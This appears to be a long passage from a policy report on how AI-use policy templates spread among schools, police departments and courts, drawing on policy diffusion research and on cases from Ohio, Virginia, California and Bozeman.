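Learning and imitation are easy to confuse. Shipan and Volden compare learning to keeping away from a hot stove after seeing someone get burned, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did.

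They tested all four mechanisms on the 675 US cities with at least 50,000 people, from 1975 to 2000. For each year they recorded whether a city adopted its first rule on smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants or young people's access to tobacco. They could not observe officials' motives, so they used a stand-in for each mechanism. The stand-in for learning was the share of the state's population already living under a local rule of that kind. For imitation, it was whether the nearest bigger city had the rule; for competition, how the city's population compared with that of nearby cities without the rule; and for coercion, whether the state had passed its own law or barred local ones.

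All four mechanisms mattered. In a city of 50,000, the odds of adopting a rule in a given year were 59% higher if the nearest bigger city already had it. In a city of 500,000 they were 34% higher, and at about 1.2 million people the effect disappeared. A city without a rule adopted one in only about 1.5% of years, so odds 59% higher would raise that to about 2.4%. The bigger neighbour's influence fell by almost half when Shipan and Volden looked two years back, while the effects of learning and competition mostly lasted.

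Larger cities learned more. Each additional percentage point of the state's population covered by a rule raised the odds of adoption by 4.7% in a city of 500,000 and by 3.2% in a city of 50,000. A state law that barred local rules cut the odds by 94%, and this effect did not clearly vary with city size.

Shipan and Volden conclude that smaller cities imitate more and learn less, which may leave them with policies that do not suit their residents. But the smallest cities they studied had 50,000 people, while most American towns have fewer than 5,000. Extending their equation to a town of 5,000 barely changes the result, giving odds 62% higher instead of 59%, and nobody knows whether the equation holds for towns that small.

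Competition probably matters little for AI policies, since people are unlikely to choose a restaurant based on a town's chatbot policy. Coercion usually pushes towards adoption instead, as when Ohio required its schools to have an AI policy.

Of the ways policies spread, learning is the hardest to apply to AI policies. Shipan and Volden could treat wide adoption as a sign of success because research had shown that smoking rules work and cities rarely repealed them. They accept that this shortcut is less reliable without evidence of success, which AI policies lack. A template used by 300 districts may be good, or the later districts may have adopted it only because many others had.

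### Why organisations come to resemble each other

Shipan and Volden studied governments that pass laws. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell had a broader explanation that covers police departments, schools and firms. Their 1983 essay, reprinted as DiMaggio and Powell (2000), *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields*, describes how people try to change their organisations for sensible reasons but end up making them more alike.

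DiMaggio and Powell identify three pressures that make organisations more alike. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as a government or a funder. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who do not know what works copy an organisation that seems to know. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members have similar training and belong to the same associations.

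A small police department faces all three pressures. An insurer may pay for its Lexipol subscription, nobody in the department knows what a good chatbot policy looks like, and the chief reads the same websites and goes to the same conferences as other chiefs. DiMaggio and Powell would therefore expect small organisations' AI policies to look much alike. Their essay doesn't test its hypotheses, so it can't show which pressure matters most.

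Walker's tree seems to leave out professional associations, which can send one text to towns a thousand miles apart without going through a leading city. A template author may therefore reach more small organisations through a state association of police chiefs than through the biggest city in the region.

### Copying and staff

In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Jansa, Hansen and Gray (2018) collected nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread among US states between 1982 and 2014. For each bill, they found the most similar one that another state had passed earlier and scored the similarity from 0 to 100. They compared these scores with an index of how professional each legislature is, based on its staff, session length and members' pay.

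Less professional legislatures copied more. The predicted similarity score was 20.7 points higher in New Hampshire, at the bottom of the professionalism index, than in California, at the top. With a second index, the gap was 14 points. Bills were about nine points more similar when an interest group had circulated a model bill, and later adopters copied more than early ones.

People who copy a template can copy mistakes that a careful reader would catch. Jansa and colleagues mention a Missouri bill that the governor vetoed because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model bill.

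Legislators without staff may copy more because they have nobody to rewrite a bill or check its references. Spending on staff was the strongest of the three components, but the result was not statistically significant under a second method, and Jansa and colleagues call it suggestive. In a later study of 18 policies, *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures*, Hansen and Jansa (2021) found that legislatures with few resources rewrote complex policies about as much as those with many, and that the difference between them came from simpler policies.

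If small organisations behave like legislatures, they will work through a long AI policy but pass a one-page policy unchanged, even where it doesn't fit. They may not work through the long policy either, because even the least professional legislature has more help than a small town's clerk.

### How to measure copied text

Jansa and colleagues used a measure called cosine similarity, which compares how often each word appears in two documents, regardless of word order. "The teacher must tell the parent" and "The parent must tell the teacher" would get a perfect score, although they put the duty on different people.

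Another method compares short sequences of words. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, set out the mathematics and tested it on 30 million web pages, to find those that were nearly identical. The first step is to split each text into every run of, say, five consecutive words. "Staff must not enter students' names into chatbots" has eight words and gives four sequences:

1. staff must not enter students'
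2. must not enter students' names
3. not enter students' names into
4. enter students' names into chatbots

Suppose that a template clause has 44 words and a school district's version of it has 54. If no five-word sequence repeats within either clause, the template has 40 sequences and the district's version has 50. If the two clauses share 30 of these, together they contain 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 different sequences.

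| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How alike are the two clauses? | 30 shared ÷ 60 in either clause | 0.5 |
| How much of the template survives? | 30 shared ÷ 40 in the template | 75% |
| How much of the district's clause comes from the template? | 30 shared ÷ 50 in the district's clause | 60% |

Broder calls the overlap divided by the total "resemblance", and the share of one text that also appears in another "containment". For templates, the containment of the template in the adopted policy is usually the better measure, because adopters add text. If a district copied all 40 of a template's sequences into a policy that has 400, containment would be 100%, but resemblance would be 40 ÷ 400 = 0.1, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the district had ignored the template. Resemblance is more useful for comparing two finished policies, such as the manuals of two departments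 with the same supplier.

Neither figure shows whether a change matters, so somebody still has to read the changes. Changing one word in the middle of a clause breaks five sequences. If a district only changes "must" to "should", 35 of the 40 sequences survive, or 87.5%, although the rule has become much weaker. Changing "students" to "pupils" gives the same result without changing the rule. In a real case from Jansa and colleagues, Oklahoma's 2011 law on using deadly force in self-defence had a cosine similarity score of 88 out of 100 with Florida's 2005 law, but Oklahoma's law extended the protection to people at work.

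Matching short word sequences picks up phrases that everybody uses, while matching long ones misses passages that an adopter has lightly edited. Even five-word sequences can mislead, because any two school policies that name the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act share two of them. A researcher can remove the names of laws before comparing texts, or check how much the template overlaps with policies written before it.

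Even when two texts have a high similarity score, researchers need dates, and sometimes a third text, to tell who copied whom. Jansa and colleagues point out that a state that seems to have copied its neighbour may have copied an interest group's model bill, directly or through the neighbour.

### AI guidance for schools in 35 states and Puerto Rico

The most detailed evidence on AI templates comes from a study that Memon and colleagues at the University of Washington published in November 2026. They read 36 documents totalling 1,539 pages and traced 5,351 references in them to 328 sources. They also looked at which states cited each other, compared the documents' wording with TeachAI's, and tested whether a state's population, resources or politics correlated with the subjects it covered.

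Two-thirds of the sources (219) appear in only one state's document, and any two documents share on average about one in eight of their combined sources. The widely shared sources are federal laws and a few national organisations. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act appears in 29 documents, TeachAI in 28 (78%) and a federal law on children's online privacy in 27. States in the same region are no more alike in their sources than states far apart. This does not fit Walker's account of regional leaders very well, but DiMaggio and Powell would expect it where professionals rely on the same national bodies.

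Copying TeachAI is a stronger form of influence than citing it. Wyoming's guidance uses TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. To look for unacknowledged copying by states, Memon and colleagues searched for ten-word phrases that documents shared and found 6,239. They also used software that compares meaning and found 88 pairs of nearly identical sentences.

The 6,239 phrases overlap. A copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them, so about 70 such passages could produce the total. If the count adds up every pair of documents, a passage that four documents share would also count six times. At 300 words a page, the 36 documents have about 460,000 words, so word-for-word sharing probably accounts for a few per cent of the text at most. Some text was copied, but most state guidance is not a copy of TeachAI's.

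States borrowed even less openly from each other. Twenty-one of them cited at least one other state, for a total of 61 citations. Of these, 53 only pointed readers to the other state's work, in a footnote or a list of resources. In the other eight, which Memon and colleagues call explicit adoptions, a state took something specific and acknowledged it. For example, North Carolina and Ohio used Washington's model of how people and AI should share a task, and North Dakota used North Carolina's plan for introducing AI.

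Oregon, North Carolina and Washington were among the first to publish and are among the most cited. Publishing early did not guarantee citations, though. California published a month after Oregon, and only four states cite it. The paper discloses that its first author helped write Washington's guidance, and one author coded these citations. The coding rules are explicit enough that this probably made little difference, but it would be good for someone else to repeat the coding.

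Memon and colleagues also expected states to write about the problems they have. They made 16 comparisons between states that cover a subject and states that don't, and only one difference was statistically significant. It was in Native students' share of enrolment, which had a median of 10.3% in states whose guidance discussed tribal or Indigenous communities and 0.4% in the others. States that discussed rural or underserved districts had a smaller share of rural residents (a median of 16.6% against 28.1%), though that could be chance. States that covered a subject did not differ significantly from the others in the share of Democrats in the legislature, household broadband, pupils' eligibility for free or reduced-price lunches, or spending per pupil.

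A result of "no significant difference" means little when nearly every state does the same thing. For example, 33 of the 36 documents cover training for teachers. States that cover it spent a median of $17,181 per pupil and the others $13,622, but only three states are in the second group, too few to tell whether the difference is real or due to chance.

### Does low capacity lead to copying?

The school study seems to contradict Jansa and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. Jansa and colleagues compared legislatures' staff and other resources with how much text they copied, and found that those with fewer resources copied more. Memon and colleagues compared school spending and broadband with which subjects a document mentions. A state could cover the same subjects as every other state in its own words, or copy a template and cover fewer subjects.

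Spending per pupil is also a poor measure of the staff available to write the guidance. A state can spend heavily on schools and still have only one person in its education department working on AI. The study is therefore consistent with Memon and colleagues' view that states borrowed because they were short of time and expertise, but does not test it.

If Jansa and colleagues' result carries over, the education departments with the fewest technology or policy staff should have kept the most text from TeachAI's template. A researcher could test this by comparing those staff numbers with how much of the template survives in each of the 36 documents. The test should take fairly little work, mostly counting staff, because Memon and colleagues plan to release the documents in machine-readable form. Wyoming would fit the pattern, but one state isn't enough to establish it, and 36 documents may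 be too few to detect anything but a strong effect.

There are many more town governments and police departments, and a similar study could compare departments of five officers with departments of fifty. Until somebody does this, the claim that the smallest organisations copy most rests on research about legislatures and cities of 50,000 or more people. The claim seems likely to be true, because rewriting a policy takes the same number of hours in any organisation and small organisations have fewer hours available.

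### Learning or imitation

A chief who adopts a template word for word may have compared it with three others and found it the best, or may not have read it. Jansa and colleagues make the same point about legislators, who may copy a bill exactly after careful thought or because they do not know what it will do. The adopted text is the same either way, so measuring text reuse cannot distinguish the two cases.

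Similar policies do not prove that one organisation influenced another. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes diffusion, which is a process, from convergence, which is the degree to which policies become more alike. Nearly all the state documents on schools cover data privacy, but the states might have included it independently because the same federal laws apply to all of them.

Adopters who use a template author's text may not be learning in Shipan and Volden's sense, which means finding out what happened to earlier adopters. In a 2015 article for LSE, Jansa and Garrett reported that on the two issues they had studied, legislators tended to start from interest groups' model bills and not from other states' experiments. The states that used TeachAI's text seem to have done much the same. Oregon published the first state guidance in August 2023, so states had little experience to draw on, and none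 had yet tried out the advice in TeachAI's toolkit.

A department without its own specialist can sensibly rely on an outside one. But a district may trust its state, which trusted TeachAI, which had to rely on its own judgement. All three can act reasonably without anyone finding out whether the rules work.

Evidence about how organisations behave before and after they adopt could show which process is at work.

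| Evidence | If adopters are learning | If adopters are imitating |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | They wait for results, and some adopt years later | Most follow a prominent adopter quickly or not at all |
| Whom they follow | Organisations of any size whose policy worked | The biggest or best-known organisation nearby |
| What they change | Clauses that do not fit their staff or state law | The name and the logo |
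| Known mistakes | They correct them | They copy them, as in Missouri |
| Bad results elsewhere | They amend or drop the clause | They keep it |
| What they discuss | Costs and effects | Who else has adopted it |

Shipan and Volden's study looked at when cities adopt policies and whom they follow, and it found signs of both learning and imitation. *Policy Diffusion*, a study of smoking restrictions in US states, examined how people described the restrictions. As more states in a state's network adopted them, descriptions of their practical consequences changed, but moral arguments for them did not. That looks more like learning, since people who only wanted to resemble their neighbours would have less reason to discuss consequences.

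There is less evidence on whether copying harms the people a policy should protect. Jansa told Route Fifty (2022) that laws on vaping, bullying and organ donation were about 12% less successful in states that had copied more of them. He added that having the law at all brought most of the benefit, which is encouraging for templates. States that copy because they are short of staff may also lack people to enforce the law, which would produce the same gap even if the copied wording were perfect.

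A template author can easily collect some of the missing evidence. A download form could ask which other texts the organisation considered, what it changed and why. If most adopters report no alternatives and change only the organisation's name, the author should assume that nobody else will catch a mistake and check the text more carefully. The author could also ask the first ten adopters to report after a year on which clauses staff ignored or misunderstood, and publish the answers with the template so that later adopters can learn from them.

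## Requiring or rewarding adoption

A policy may take years to spread if organisations adopt it only by copying one another. Legislatures, regulators and insurers can speed this up by requiring the policy or by making it a condition of something organisations want.

| Method | Example | What an organisation without a policy risks |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to have a policy | Ohio's public schools | Being in breach of state law |
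| Condition on use | Facial recognition in Virginia's police, 2022 to 2026; generative AI in California's courts | The right to use the technology |
| Condition on access | FBI criminal justice data | Its connection to the databases |
| Safe harbour | US financial privacy notices | Protection if somebody challenges its wording |
| Insurance | Police liability cover | A free subscription, a lower premium or the cover itself |

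### A duty with a default text: Ohio

Ohio's 2025 state budget, House Bill 96, required school districts, community schools (Ohio's name for charter schools) and specialised STEM schools to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026. It also gave the state education department until 31 December 2025 to write a model policy, which the department released on 30 December. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI Model Policy for Ohio Districts and Schools* includes the statute, which is two short paragraphs long and lets a district adopt the state's text.

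Tennessee passed a law on AI policies for school boards and public universities in 2024, before Ohio passed a similar one for public schools. WHIO's *Ohio becomes first state to require AI policies in public schools* repeats the common claim that Ohio was first, while Axios' *Ohio schools must set AI policies by mid-2026* (2025) more cautiously calls it one of the first.

The Ohio statute does not specify what a district's policy must contain. KJK's *Ohio’s July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that a district complies if it adopts the model policy word for word. By the same reasoning, a board could probably comply with a one-paragraph policy of its own.

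There seems to be no official count of how many districts met the deadline. WHIO contacted 17 districts in its region before the deadline, and 11 (65%) said they were already ahead of the requirement, but districts with a policy are the most likely to tell a reporter about it. The Ohio School Boards Association saw no clear trend in whether its members were adopting the AI templates it offers, according to Children Infobank, a site that summarises education news. The Morning Journal's *Beaver Local school board discusses requirements on AI, cybersecurity* (2026) reported that one district's board was still discussing the requirement in June 2026.

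No one seems to have counted how many Ohio districts adopted the state's text unchanged. Even if every district has adopted a policy, they may be using several templates, because boards can also use the association's text or a commercial service. KJK notes that many boards run their policy changes through Neola.

Nobody appears to be responsible for checking that districts have adopted a policy. The statute does not require a district to send its policy to the state, and it sets no penalty for missing the deadline. The legislature told the department to collect data on how districts use AI, according to the Dayton Daily News, and the department could ask for each policy as part of that work. Until it does, a parent, reporter or lawyer is most likely to discover a missing policy.

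An outsider could produce the missing count with little work, because Ohio's boards must adopt policies in open session. Checking a random sample of 100 of the state's roughly 600 traditional districts, at 15 minutes each, would take a research assistant 25 hours, and the result would usually be within ten percentage points of the true figure. The same 100 texts would also show how much of the state's wording each district kept.

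A district can comply with the AI mandate and still break other laws. KJK's main example is *William A. v. Clarksville-Montgomery County School System*, a 2025 decision of the federal appeals court that covers Ohio. A dyslexic student graduated with a 3.4 grade average although he could not read properly. To write a paper, he would dictate a topic, paste it into an AI program such as ChatGPT, and run the result through Grammarly. The court held that the school system had denied him the education that federal law guarantees to disabled children, because the tools and other accommodations let him complete his work without learning to read.

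Ohio's model covers special education only by giving it a representative on each district's AI workgroup and suggesting that districts review related policies. It also has no rule on software that claims to detect AI writing, although a school that relies on such software may punish an innocent student. KJK sells advice on AI policies and so gains from finding gaps in free ones, but a superintendent can confirm these two gaps by reading the model.

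Some districts did much more than the statute required. Mad River Local Schools, near Dayton, spent about three years developing its policy. It held three sessions with the Montgomery County Educational Service Center, a regional body that supports districts, to write a playbook of approved tools and examples of good and bad uses. A regional centre could do most of this work once for a dozen districts. A state that imposes a deadline might therefore get more from funding such centres than from improving its model policy.

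In Montana, where adoption is not mandatory, the school boards association released standard wording in autumn 2025. By June 2026, districts in Missoula, Florence and Stevensville were still considering how much of it to use, according to GovTech's *Montana School Boards Gradually Adopt AI Guidelines* (2026). Ohio's deadline probably made many boards decide sooner, but there is no evidence yet that it improved their policies.

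### A condition on use: facial recognition in Virginia

In 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it. Legislators lifted the ban a year later (Associated Press, *Virginia lifts ban on police facial recognition technology*, 2022). The new act allowed police to use the technology for 14 listed purposes, such as identifying a suspect or a missing person (Virginia General Assembly, *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, 2022).

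The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* required the State Police to write a model policy covering training, record keeping and a second examiner to confirm any initial finding. A department that wanted to use facial recognition had to adopt the model or write a policy that met or exceeded its standards, and publish its policy before using the technology on a case.

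The act also set conditions that did not depend on the policy. The software had to score at least 98% for true matches in federal tests. Police could not cite a match as grounds for a warrant. By 1 April each year, the chief of any department that used the technology had to publish a report that included the number of searches, the types of crime and the demographics of the people searched for.

An officer who broke the department's policy on facial recognition committed a misdemeanour, and a second breach meant dismissal and a more serious charge. Few template policies have such force. The penalty gave departments a reason to copy the State Police model unchanged, because a chief who wrote stricter rules would have exposed officers to prosecution for breaking them.

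The act required a state agency to analyse the published reports and advise on training, data storage and accuracy across racial groups. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) explains that no local or campus department had reported any use in 2023 or 2024. The State Police, who had the software, reported no use from 2022 to 2024 and gave it up in March 2024. With nothing to analyse, the agency made no recommendations.

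It then surveyed 199 local and campus police departments and got usable replies from 154. Of these, 151 said they had not used facial recognition in those two years, even through another agency or a vendor, and three said they had. Two of the three had not reported it because the searches concerned ongoing investigations, and the other did not know it had to report.

Most departments probably did not use the technology because they could not afford it or were not interested. Of the 151 departments, 132 had never considered it. These departments could choose more than one reason, and 67 chose lack of money, 57 had never thought of it, 37 lacked staff and 22 did not think it would help with their cases. The agency reports 33% for money because it divides by all 202 reasons chosen, but 67 of 132 departments is 51%.

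There is less evidence that the rules put departments off. The agency counted eight departments that cited difficulty with the model policy or the reporting guide, by adding the five that chose the guide to the three that chose the policy. Departments could choose both, so the true number is between five and eight, or 4% to 6% of the 132. Another department, one of the 19 that had considered the technology and decided against it, cited the model policy.

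The rules may have deterred more departments than that, because chiefs who reported a lack of staff may have been thinking partly of second examiners and annual reports. One department called the law "a moving target" and refused to spend tax money on it. But a department that cannot spare a second examiner probably should not run these searches, so a few refusals for that reason may mean the condition worked.

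The survey also found that none of the three departments that used the technology had published a report. The act let chiefs leave out information that might compromise an investigation, but that exception seems to cover particular details, not the whole report. Publishing only the total number of searches would seldom compromise an investigation.

Other users may also have failed to disclose their use in the survey. Answering "yes" meant telling a state agency about a use that the department had not reported, and a chief may not know that a detective has tried a face-search website. The agency had no usable answer from 45 departments, and it did not survey sheriffs' offices, although the model policy has a blank for a sheriff's office. Several Virginia police agencies have told the State Crime Commission that they were not following other surveillance rules, in this case new laws on camera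 footage, according to The Franklin News-Post.

Low use is still the best explanation for most of the zeros, because departments had little reason to lie about lacking money. The reporting rule's weakness was that it applied only to departments that used the technology, so a department that never used it and one that hid its use both published nothing. If every department had to file a one-line return each year, even to report no searches, the state would at least know which departments to ask when returns were missing.

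The 2022 act expired on 1 July 2026, and its reporting duty ended with it. By 17 July, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* no longer required annual reports and again barred campus police from using the technology unless a statute expressly allowed it. The same act governed local police, so the 2021 ban should apply to them again too. The last reports, covering 2025, were due in April 2026, and nobody has to report searches made in the first half of 2026.

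The 2021 ban covered only local and campus police, so the State Police, who wrote the model policy, now appear to have no specific state rule on facial recognition. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a guide to new laws for prosecutors and police, lists the act as expiring and shows no replacement. It also does not list a bill on police policies for AI systems in general that was introduced in the Virginia General Assembly (2026).

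### A condition on use with set contents: California's courts

Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court, in force since 1 September 2025, similarly requires any court that does not ban generative AI for court work to have a policy on it. Courts had until 15 December 2025 to adopt one. A court can therefore comply by issuing a one-line ban or by copying the judicial branch's model policy.

Unlike Ohio's statute, the rule prescribes much of the policy's content. A court's policy must bar staff from entering confidential information into public AI systems and require them to check AI output and correct mistakes. It must also require the court to disclose when a document for the public consists entirely of AI output. Anyone can check whether a court's policy is complete by comparing it with this list.

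The requirement covers judges only when they are not deciding cases. California has a separate, advisory standard for their rulings, so that standard covers the most serious risk, an invented precedent in a judgment.

### A condition on access: FBI data

Almost every American police department depends on the FBI's databases of warrants, criminal records and stolen property. An agency that wants access must follow the FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy. The FBI and the state agencies that manage the connections normally audit users every three years, and they can cut off an agency that fails to comply. The policy therefore binds thousands of small departments without a vote in any legislature or town council.

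Although the June 2026 version has no rule on generative AI, its general rules should already stop an officer from pasting someone's criminal record into a consumer chatbot, because a company that handles such data must accept the FBI's security terms and have its staff screened. But the officer would have to work that out from a document of several hundred pages. One added sentence barring staff from entering this data into any AI system the agency has not approved under the policy would probably reach more police departments than any AI template has.

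The rule would also be the easiest in this field to add to an existing audit. The burden on each department would be small if it only needed a list of approved systems, and larger if the FBI also required logs.

This method works only for risks to the data. If a chatbot adds an invented detail to a burglary report, a security audit will find no breach because no data has leaked. The FBI is also unlikely to disconnect a department over a minor violation, because the department's officers could then no longer check whether a driver they had stopped was wanted for murder. So a small department may reasonably expect only a warning letter.

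### Safe harbour: the financial privacy notice

The best evidence on safe harbours comes from banking. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, American financial institutions must tell customers how they share personal information. The early notices were long and hard to compare. In 2009 eight federal agencies issued a short model form and promised that any institution using it properly would meet the law's requirements for the content of notices. The form is optional, but thousands of institutions use it.

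The form has fixed wording and a table of reasons for sharing information, such as marketing by the institution itself or by other companies. For each reason, the institution answers set questions about whether it shares the information and whether the customer can limit this.

Because the layout is the same everywhere, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of U.S. Financial Institutions' Standardized Privacy Notices* (Cranor, Leon and Ur, 2016) could use software to read the notices of 6,191 institutions. It found large differences in practices, even between institutions of the same type, and larger institutions shared more. The institutions' own answers revealed mistakes or violations. Some notices contradicted themselves, and some institutions did not let customers limit sharing where the law required them to.

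The safe harbour therefore raised uptake without guaranteeing that institutions filled in the form correctly. It made errors easy to find, though, and a regulator could use the same software to write to every institution that gave an illegal answer. The study covers only what institutions told customers, so it would not have detected a bank that ticked "No" and sold the information anyway.

Ohio's model has no comparable protection. KJK describes it as a starting point and not a safe harbour, because adopting it satisfies the AI statute but gives no defence to a claim under privacy or disability law. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, comes closer by giving a defence to those who substantially comply with a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. But a framework is a method for managing risk, so a small firm can't adopt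 it just by filling in its name. It would need records to prove that it had followed the method.

A template author can copy the useful part of the privacy notice, its fixed form, without any change in the law. Organisations could still edit the rest of the policy, but the first page would be a fixed form with questions about which AI tools the organisation has approved, whether staff may enter personal data into them, who handles complaints and when the last check took place. A state could then compare 600 districts in an afternoon and see which had left the complaints question blank. A legislature could go further and limit the safe harbour to organisations whose answers are true.

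The European Union's AI Act provides for templates of this fill-in kind. Public bodies, and some private ones, must assess how certain high-risk AI systems would affect people's rights before first using them. The Act requires the Commission's AI Office to produce a questionnaire to help with this, and to supply standard templates for small businesses when the board of national regulators asks for them. A questionnaire is harder to adopt without thinking than a finished policy because an organisation has to answer it about its own system, although staff can still paste in the vendor's answers.

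These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for most of the uses concerned. A European town should confirm the date that now applies to its system before planning around the questionnaire. The Commission's best-known template under the Act, published in July 2025, is for companies that build general-purpose models to summarise their training data, and does not help a deployer write rules for staff.

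### Insurers

Most American police agencies have liability insurance, often through a pool that many towns share. The biggest cities usually pay claims themselves. In *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017), the legal scholar John Rappaport drew on interviews with nearly forty insurance representatives, lawyers and consultants to show that insurers influence the departments they cover by supplying model policies and training, auditing them, adjusting premiums and sometimes threatening to drop them.

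The threat can be serious. In 2010 the small city of Maywood, California, lost its insurance after a run of claims against its police, disbanded the department and paid the county sheriff to patrol instead. An insurer can put this kind of pressure on a town whose council has failed to control its police, and can do so without the public hearing that a new law would get.

Paying for a template is a milder method. Eagly and Schwartz found that some insurers in California gave their members Lexipol subscriptions. Whether this makes financial sense depends on which claims it prevents. At $5,600 a year per department, about what Lexipol charged in Franklin, a pool of 100 departments would pay $560,000 a year. Lexipol's sales material gave an average payout of $20,000 for litigated claims before adoption. To break even at that average, the pool would have to prevent 28 claims a year, a great many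 for small departments that are seldom sued. But if better rules prevented one $3 million judgment every five years, they would save an average of $600,000 a year and cover the cost.

Rappaport shows that insurers can change police practice, but does not show how often they do. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that scholars overrate insurers as regulators. Towns can switch to a cheaper insurer that asks fewer questions.

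Some insurers are limiting their cover for AI instead of trying to improve how their customers use it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Insurers including W. R. Berkley have drafted broader exclusions. An insurer that excludes AI claims has no financial reason to promote good AI policies, because it will not pay for the mistakes.

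Public pools often write their own terms, so these exclusions may or may not apply to a given town. Before adopting a template, a clerk should ask the insurer in writing whether the cover includes harm caused by AI output, and whether a breach of the town's own AI policy could affect a claim. If the town could lose its cover over a breach, a strict clause that nobody follows may be worse than no clause. A pool that wants its members to adopt strict rules should promise not to refuse claims because a member broke them.

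## Fitting the template to one organisation and keeping it current

A chief can get a template through a state mandate or a free subscription, but someone in the organisation still has to adapt it. This takes seven steps.

1. **Inventory.** List the AI tools that staff already use, including free chatbots and AI features inside software the organisation bought for something else.
2. **Law and contracts.** Check the template against state law, the insurance policy, any union agreement and the contract for each tool on the list.
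3. **Roles.** Write a real post beside every duty, and reassign or remove duties that nobody can carry out.
4. **Consultation.** Show the draft to the people who will have to follow it and the people it will affect.
5. **Approval.** Take it to whoever has the authority to adopt it, such as the chief or the school board.
6. **Publication.** Put the adopted text, with its date, where staff and residents can find it.
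7. **Review.** Set the next review date and name the person responsible.

Approval is the step that satisfies a mandate, but it is better to start with an inventory of the AI tools already in use. Chula Vista, California, is a good example of why. In September 2025 its city council voted to go ahead with buying AI tools from Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, for close to $1 million over four years. By then, according to KPBS's *Chula Vista police reports and AI* (2025), officers had used one of them, a report-writing program called Draft One, for more than 200 reports, including arrest reports. The police said 30 people had tested it, while an earlier news report had put the number at about eight.

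An inventory doesn't have to take long. In a department of nine officers, a 15-minute conversation with each takes a little over two hours. Officers will leave things out if they expect punishment, so the chief should probably promise first that nobody will get into trouble for what they list.

### Lexipol's text in Bozeman

Lexipol ends its 2024 sample policy with notes on which sections to edit. It invites customers to rewrite the section on using generative AI, but recommends changing the prohibited uses only by adding to them. It advises against changing the AI coordinator's duties without expert help.

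Bozeman's policy of January 2026 fits this advice except on the coordinator. The department replaced the section on use with its own rules on accuracy, confidentiality, transparency, bias and copyright. It kept the prohibited uses and added a ban on generative AI for officers still in field training, presumably so that they learn to write reports themselves.

Bozeman's policy omits the template's section on the AI coordinator. It gives one of the coordinator's 13 duties, making sure that contracts protect the department's data, to the chief and the city's IT director. It drops the rest, including the list of approved systems, the audits and the review of the policy. But the training clause still begins "The AI coordinator should ensure", so it assigns officers' training to a post that the policy no longer creates. Bozeman may have appointed a coordinator some other way, but an officer could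 not learn that from the policy.

A draft from the San Diego Community College District police, dated February 2025, has the same error but otherwise follows Lexipol almost word for word. The error may be Lexipol's rather than the two departments', since the company may have changed its master text after publishing the sample. Either way, searching the finished draft for every job title would have caught it. Milwaukee kept the coordinator and added a committee.

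Some of Bozeman's own wording causes new problems. Officers must "never" share personal information with generative AI, yet a few lines later the policy provides for agreements with vendors when the tool needs protected information. The definition of generative AI lists Draft One by name, and a program that drafts police reports will almost always handle people's names. Bozeman also exempts "integrated AI tools such as using Google search function", although Google now puts AI-written answers above its search results. The policy may not cover an officer who relies on one of those answers for a point of law.

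The disclosure rule is firmer than Lexipol's, since it replaces "should" with "shall" and supplies the exact statement. But officers must add the statement to "any document" they create with AI, and it certifies an "accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events", which suits a burglary report but makes little sense on a recruitment poster.

### Virginia's plate-reader policy

Virginia is a better place to study default wording, because several departments started from the same state text. Automated licence plate readers (ALPRs) photograph passing vehicles and compare their plates with a "hot list" of wanted plates. The Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies*, enacted in 2025, lists nine things a department's policy must include, from training requirements to an internal audit at least every 30 days. The state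 also told its police to write a model policy, the Virginia State Police's *Automatic License Plate Recognition System Model Policy* (2025).

Northern Virginia Community College Police Department's *Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs)* (2026) reproduces most of the state's text and now carries a Lexipol copyright line. Staunton Police Department's *Automated License Plate Reader* (2026) and Frederick County Sheriff's Office's *Automatic License Plate Recognition* (2025) also follow the state's text closely.

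| State model | Northern Virginia Community College | Staunton | Frederick County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with authority "should" run the programme | A sergeant or above | The commander of a named division | "An individual", no rank given |
| Training "should occur bi-annually" | Kept | Interval dropped | Interval dropped |
| "Agencies shall" keep training records | Kept | Records go in the employee's training file | "The Sheriff's Office shall" |
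| Audit at least 5% of searches each month | Kept | State Police do the audits | Kept |
| A remark on the legal definition of a law enforcement agency | Turned into a duty to check who is asking for data | Kept as a remark | Kept as a remark |

The college chose a rank for the programme's manager and added sanctions for misuse, up to dismissal. It also decided that detectives may add plates to its own hot list with their commander's approval, and that others need the chief's. Staunton uses the State Police's system, so it rewrote the audit clause to match.

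The parts the college left unchanged were mostly numbers, intervals and definitions. The 5% audit rate comes from the State Police, not the statute. If a campus force ran 40 searches a month, it would check two, and a random sample would have a one-in-twenty chance of including any given improper search. At three minutes each, someone could check all 40 in two hours.

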